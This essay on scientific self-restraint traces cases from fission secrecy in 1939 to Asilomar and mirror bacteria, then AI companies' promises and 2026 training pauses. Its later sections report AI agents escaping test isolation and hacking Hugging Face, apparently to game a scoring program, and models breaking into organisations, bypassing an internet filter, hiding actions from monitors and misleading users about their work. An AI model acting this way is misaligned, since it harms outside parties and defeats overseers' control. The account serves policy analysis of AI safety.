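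Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, also doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and he thought it would be very hard to hide important results from military experts. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that such doubts were common. Nuclear physicists in 1939 thought the next generation would build a weapon, if anyone did, so they did not examine the consequences closely.

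Only two teams were then doing the decisive experiment, one at Columbia and one under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie about the danger and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about fission but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed Szilárd had given up. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

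The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, again pressed Fermi not to publish. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the papers. When the French paper appeared, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also thought Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them in withholding results, because the Americans could read French results without sharing their own.

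Szilárd and his friends had a plan to delay publication while protecting researchers' credit for their discoveries. Researchers would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival team in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Bohr went along despite his doubts. The editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, joined too. By early April, the French were the only important group that had not joined.

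Joliot-Curie refused. His team later recalled several reasons:

- He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The team hoped to develop nuclear power and might have trouble raising money if somebody else published first.
- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.
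- They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington team had already made their discovery, so they thought the secret was out.

Some of these reasons came from bad communication. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Joliot-Curie had to judge whether his rivals would hold back, as a company would. He had a letter from Szilárd and a cable from one of Szilárd's friends, but he had heard nothing from Fermi.

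On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April. According to The New York Review of Books, by that October the German project had taken over a leading physics institute in Berlin and recruited Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission.

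Nobody knows how long the pact would have lasted if Joliot-Curie had joined. Ord reports that Joliot-Curie, Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer all independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing of fission. Other physicists would probably have measured the neutrons before long. But the war began less than five months after the French paper appeared, and scientists in Britain and France then stopped publishing on fission anyway. A pact that lasted only until September might therefore have kept the crucial number secret for much longer.

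### The censorship of 1940

American physicists went on publishing after the war began. Szilárd and Albert Einstein had persuaded the government to set up a committee on uranium, but the committee left secrecy to the scientists. When Szilárd raised the issue of secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists get together and censor themselves.

Szilárd had already held back his own paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor could probably work. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He knew that this was a greater sacrifice for a young physicist than for him, and had proposed a special fund to pay people who gave up a chance at recognition.

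In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and he agreed to delay publication. But in June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection to fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain.

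The lasting solution came from Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who chaired a small subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. His committee passed each paper around by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Breit expected to publish those eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. The system held when researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium that December. According to Inference, the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

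Breit's plan was close to the one that had failed a year earlier, but circumstances had changed. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before. Breit also needed the consent of only one country's physicists and editors. Above all, American physicists now thought that secrecy would help their own side win a race, whereas Szilárd had asked Joliot-Curie in 1939 to risk losing one.

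### How much the secrecy delayed Germany

The most famous withheld result was Fermi and Anderson's measurement, in the spring of 1940, of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor fuelled with ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium, and the moderator must absorb very few of them. Fermi and Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied after a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilárd's side.

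German physicists concluded the opposite and gave up on graphite. They relied instead on heavy water, which was rare, and they never got enough of it, partly because the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the main plant in Norway. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

Later research gives reasons to doubt this. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) describes the usual story, in which Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen mistakenly left air gaps between their graphite bricks in January 1941 and did not realise that traces of boron in the graphite were absorbing neutrons. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* reports that Bothe probably could not have avoided his wrong result. The Americans had made a similar error in their calculations, but they found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania. Bothe's graphite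 contained more boron than any that Fermi tested and really was unsuitable. German physicists could have learned from the American figure that purer graphite was worth looking for, but they would still have had to obtain it.

German physicists might not have noticed the withheld graphite measurements even if they had been published. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody in Germany appears to have picked them up. Germany also worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilárd. The Soviet Union did not learn of the idea until 1943, through spies, so keeping Turner's paper secret may have delayed the Soviet Union, an ally, more than Germany.

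Grace wrote a longer study of Szilárd for MIRI, and MIRI's *New report* summarises its conclusions. She judged that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average across the ways events could have gone). But any delay may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. According to Ord, one reason was that half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 emigrated.

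Secrecy also led Soviet scientists to conclude that the United States was working on a bomb. In 1940 they noticed that the names of prominent physicists had started to disappear from American journals.

The physicists held back publications but continued their research. Szilárd campaigned for an American programme and helped to build the first reactor. According to Wellerstein, the main legacy of Szilárd's campaign to restrict publication was that the physicists' voluntary review of papers became civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, military secrecy. The people who started the review had expected it to be temporary.

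The atomic scientists also lost control of what they had started. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for the government, told them not to discuss policy. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on known terms. It never reached him, and the general in charge dismissed many of the signatories. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report that concludes from such episodes that experts cannot reliably affect a decision unless they make it themselves. Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that experts need to understand the institutions they want to influence. One commenter pointed out that Bohr and Szilárd had far more influence than most scientists, and thought they failed because what they wanted was very hard to get.

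### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

Four years later the government asked scientists for advice on a weapon that nobody had built yet. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Teller and others wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from joining light nuclei, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October to advise the US Atomic Energy Commission. Glenn Seaborg was in Europe, but the other eight members all opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of them said that the United States should never build the bomb, and hoped that this example would help to limit war. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor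 Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test.

The committee also wanted the United States to make more material for atomic bombs and to develop smaller bombs for the battlefield. This made its advice easier for a government to accept, since the country would still have had powerful weapons.

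The decision belonged to President Truman. The commission was divided, and military leaders wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and announced that the United States would continue its work. The scientists' advice had delayed the programme by three months at most.

Individual scientists did not hold out for long. Hans Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb but began to help after war broke out in Korea in June 1950. Fermi returned to Los Alamos that summer to work on the calculations. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design nine months later, and one comparable to the American design in 1955.

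People still disagree about whether restraint could have worked. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited with little risk, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up after a Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would probably have failed. York's argument could still hold, because it depends only on a safe lead and a way to detect tests.

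### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Biologists had more success with recombinant DNA, which they make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people.

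By 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including several leaders of the field, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

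The deferral lasted until the meeting, seven months later, and nobody is known to have broken it. About 150 people, most of them biologists, gathered at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Some participants objected to new rules. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the deferral, and Joshua Lederberg feared that temporary guidelines would harden into law. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could face expensive lawsuits if someone in a laboratory fell ill. By most accounts, this warning helped change the mood. The next morning, nearly everyone supported the organisers' statement.

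The statement ended the deferral for most experiments, provided the precautions matched the estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its federal money.

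Compliance was high for several reasons. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Most American researchers depended on public funders, which could punish a breach without a new law. Researchers had little money to lose by waiting, since Genentech, the first company founded to use the technique, did not exist until April 1976. The deferral also covered only two kinds of experiment, so a biologist could work on something else and expect to get permission within a year or so.

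Commercial interest soon put more strain on the rules. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a team at Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. The San Francisco team used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said this was a mistake, destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, though many said they would follow them.

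The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no say at the meeting, and in 1976 their city council imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

The danger also turned out to be smaller than many biologists had feared. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years, and nobody is known to have fallen ill because of recombinant DNA from that period. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause when they lose little by pausing, but weaker evidence that a pause can prevent a disaster.

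### Bird flu, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

#### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way humans do. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. They extended it to about a year and then ended it themselves, saying they had explained the benefits of the work and given governments time to review their policies.

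The group was small, and it kept its promise. But the two teams already had their results when the pause began, and both published them during it. The researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when the pause ended.

The US government later restricted some research through its funding, so the limits applied mainly to researchers who wanted federal money. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. It lifted this pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such projects one by one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for such dangerous research until officials had written a new policy.

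#### Edited embryos

Scientists can edit the genes of a human embryo, and any child who grows from it may pass the changes on. In December 2015 the organisers of a summit in Washington, convened by American, British and Chinese academies, said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with births from edited embryos until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

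The restraint lasted less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report in which American academies said that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, and in his application for ethical approval he wrote of standing out in a competitive field. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans. Some objected in private, but none stopped him or warned the public.

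The 2015 statement could have had the support of thousands of scientists and still failed to prevent this, because one small team was enough to break it. After the births, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. No other scientist is known to have produced such a birth since, but commercial interest has grown. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

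#### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and natural predators might be unable to control it, so it could spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe.

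The group included people who had hoped to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards one and gave up the project. This was a sacrifice, but there was no product to abandon, and the scientists thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help manufacture these molecules, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules in Hangzhou, argued in *Nature* that this research should continue. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that the world still had no plan for the risk. Nobody is known to have broken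 the recommendation, though it is not yet possible to make a mirror bacterium.

### Which conditions went with success

| Case | Who had to agree | Rivalry | Money at stake | Could others see a breach? | State backing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Two leading teams and a few others | Strong, between teams | Some, in future nuclear power | Yes, in the journals | None | Failed within weeks |
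| Fission papers, 1940 | Physicists and editors in one country | Strong, but with an enemy | Little | Yes, in the journals | None at first, then full | Lasted through the war |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The president, and in the long run Soviet leaders | Extreme, between states | Large military budgets | Tests, but not research | Against restraint | President overruled the advisers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A limited number of laboratories | Moderate, between scientists | Little at first | Partly | Yes, through funders | Lasted seven months, then became rules |
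| Bird flu, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | Moderate, between scientists | Little | Partly | Weak at first, later through funders | Lasted a year |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Anyone with the skills and a clinic | Strong for those who wanted to be first | Some | Not until a birth | Uneven | One scientist broke it in under three years |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A few laboratories | Weak | Little so far | Unclear | Little so far | No known breach, but no real test |

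A small group did not guarantee success, since the 1939 plan depended on fewer teams than any of the agreements in biology and failed fastest. Rivalry fits the outcomes better than group size does. Restraint lasted when nobody expected to lose much by it, or when it helped the people practising it against an enemy. It failed when one party could gain by going ahead or feared that another would. State support helped restraint last, but a state that wanted the technology could also end it.

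Rivalry in frontier AI is strong, a great deal of money is at stake, and outsiders can't easily see what a company is training. In these ways, the field looks more like fission research in 1939 and work on the hydrogen bomb than like recombinant DNA research. But states do not yet control frontier AI, so insiders' decisions matter more than those of the hydrogen bomb's advisers did.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which people gave up or delayed a technology despite large incentives to pursue it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated:

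- **Geoengineering.** Spreading particles in the upper atmosphere could limit global warming by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the small experiments that would come first.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have banned it or made it very expensive, at an estimated cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
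- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Researchers could have tested covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. None did until several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when combined with enforced rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would pay fines and lose its standing in medicine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom credit them for approving something good. A technology that people can't use tends to improve slowly. Nuclear reactors became cheaper as companies learned from building them, but from about 1970 public opposition and tighter rules reduced construction and slowed that learning.

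Scientists seem to have the most influence early on, when a field is small and a few respected people can set its norms. But a few people can also undo those norms, as happened with geoengineering, which climate scientists avoided researching for years. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke this taboo, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

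AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its cases is whether anyone was strongly tempted to go ahead. If a challenge trial had brought a vaccine forward by a month, society would have gained enormously, but the company running the trial might have earned little more. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so the same norms might not restrain them.

The cases are also a biased sample. AI Impacts collected its examples because somebody had held back, and the cases in the table are famous because scientists argued about restraint in public. A list of successes doesn't show how many other fields tried to hold back and failed. Successes can be missing too, since researchers who quietly drop a dangerous idea may leave no record. These histories can suggest which conditions help, but they can't be used to estimate how likely restraint is to work in AI.

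AI Impacts sees two further obstacles to applying the lessons of nuclear power. First, neighbours can tell early on that someone is building a reactor, while a data centre that is training an AI model may look just like one that is updating a search engine. Second, the risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of reactors, so rules that prevent most reactors also prevent most of the danger, but if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, preventing most such systems would not be enough.

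## What AI companies and their staff have held back so far

AI companies began promising to hold back long before they had dangerous products. Most of their early promises constrained them little, because each depended on a condition that the company judged for itself.

### Early promises

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made the boldest promise to hold back. It said it would stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. This might happen, for example, when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. Nobody else can hold it to the promise, because it alone decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough.

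In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had built and released their own copy. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell, and it went on to train GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

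Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic was no longer first when it released Claude in March 2023.

That same month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer paused. Altman rejected the letter because he thought it ignored technical nuances, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Musk signed it and launched xAI a few months later.

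In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on aligning superintelligence, over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would have shrunk as the company added more. If the total tripled every year, the share would be less than 1% after three years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the alignment team had never received the promised computing power, and that OpenAI had turned down requests for much less. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

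A few days after Leike left, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set limits on the risks it would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those limits. This comes close to a promise to keep capabilities behind alignment, but each company set its own limits and the commitments included no penalty. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline and finished its framework in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report on it until weeks later, and sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments.

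### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. They used a detailed scoring scheme and based the grades on what each company had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

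The study measures how much outsiders can confirm, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights well without saying so. For anyone who wants to rely on a rival's promise, being able to confirm what the rival does matters almost as much as what it actually does.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, which limits what a race to the top could achieve without new practices. Companies also generally did not name a capability level at which they would pause development, although the Seoul commitments depended on such limits.

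### Promises with exceptions

A company can also rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The update also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

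Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had no such exception. In it, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it was sure the model needed them. But days earlier it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some of its own staff. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole framework and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

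*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an essay that imagines a future crisis at the company, quotes an appendix to the new framework that keeps some of the old duty. The essay supposes that Anthropic is two months ahead when its safety researchers lose confidence in a model. Anthropic would have to delay "as needed" until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until its lead was gone. It would therefore wait two months at most, even if the problem took a year to solve. The company has promised to do what Carlsmith calls burning its lead, but it has not promised to drop out of the race.

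The new pledge is easier to keep than the old, stricter one, which a company under pressure might well have broken. But it does little to restrain companies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 1,200 AI agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a place to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

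The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI knew more about its agents than anyone else, but it took until the 20th, a week after the attack ended, to work out that they were probably responsible.

OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted these tasks one at a time. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On 18 August it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

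OpenAI acted roughly as its framework required, since the framework called for safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But the framework had not prevented a different unreleased model from breaking into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had not rated any model Critical by then. It had also not monitored some training runs and tests that used tools, because it considered other work riskier. It is now rewriting the framework.

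OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a ten-week training run consisted entirely of such work, adding monitoring would extend it to about twelve weeks on the same chips. This delay recurs with every run, so over time it could slow OpenAI more than the pause did.

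The company reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest run on 28 August. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

### Anthropic's pause in August

In late July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. Its Mythos 5 model also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said that the model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

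At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some training for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models. Anthropic's own post describes a narrower step, in which it halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that stops a model when it seems to be trying to escape. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic gave no estimate of the pause's cost, and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after announcing the pause.

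The incidents explain the two companies' pauses more simply than the employees' July statement does, since both companies paused the kinds of work that had gone wrong. Some people in the industry credited the statement, which may have made it easier for the companies to say publicly that they were pausing. One commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before a loss of control.

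Both companies asked METR to review their incidents, which let outsiders check part of what had gone wrong, but no outsider had a schedule to check the pauses against. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### OpenAI's eleven days

On 12 September the heads of four rival developers publicly agreed to slow down. Amodei published his essay that morning, and by evening Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI didn't need to wait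 for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

Altman, who rejected a pause in 2023, still did not ask for one. He wrote that "pacing" did not mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be. He added that competition among American companies did not excuse letting capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

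OpenAI's next incident came eight days later, when an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI had also found that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

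During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws this exposed and cut frontier training off from the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

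OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed. A rival that slowed down believing OpenAI was still paused could therefore have been wrong for three weeks. This was not cheating, because OpenAI had not promised anyone a longer pause. But in the repeated game described earlier, companies need to learn quickly when the others resume.

Outsiders could confirm only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a pilot review of OpenAI's systems the day before the announcement. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

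On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI also wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that every frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. The ideal is a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of capability can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed its releases. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

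### The model OpenAI didn't release

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model did better than its predecessor at writing and long tasks, but it misled users more often about what it had and hadn't done. It also started tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this might not have been safe, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

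GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a frontier company withholding a finished model because of an alignment failure. The problem was the model's own behaviour, whereas GPT-2's developers had worried about how people would use theirs. OpenAI went without an improved product for a time, and it made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference.

But OpenAI held back only the release. InfoCity reports that OpenAI will use the model's base for further reinforcement learning and to build new models in the GPT-6 series. The capability gains are therefore not lost, and may reach customers a few months later in a version that behaves better. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

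OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and chose what to publish about them. Outsiders had little reason to doubt that the model had failed, since a company gains little by inventing a fault in its own product, but they could not tell whether earlier models had met the same standard.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Other developers kept releasing models during these pauses. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer and xAI released Grok 4.6. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 30 September, the last full day of OpenAI's second pause, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which 9to5Google described as the company's new frontier model. Google restricted access to Argon at first.

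These releases show that OpenAI's restraint did not immediately spread. At the beginning of September, Nolan counted only two leading developers that had disclosed a training pause, OpenAI and Anthropic. The releases don't show that rivals took advantage of the pauses, because developers had probably trained most of the models before the pauses began, and two weeks is too short to train a replacement.

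Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model because of concerns about safety and security. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. These positions are compatible if a company decides separately whether to delay each model.

### The White House accord

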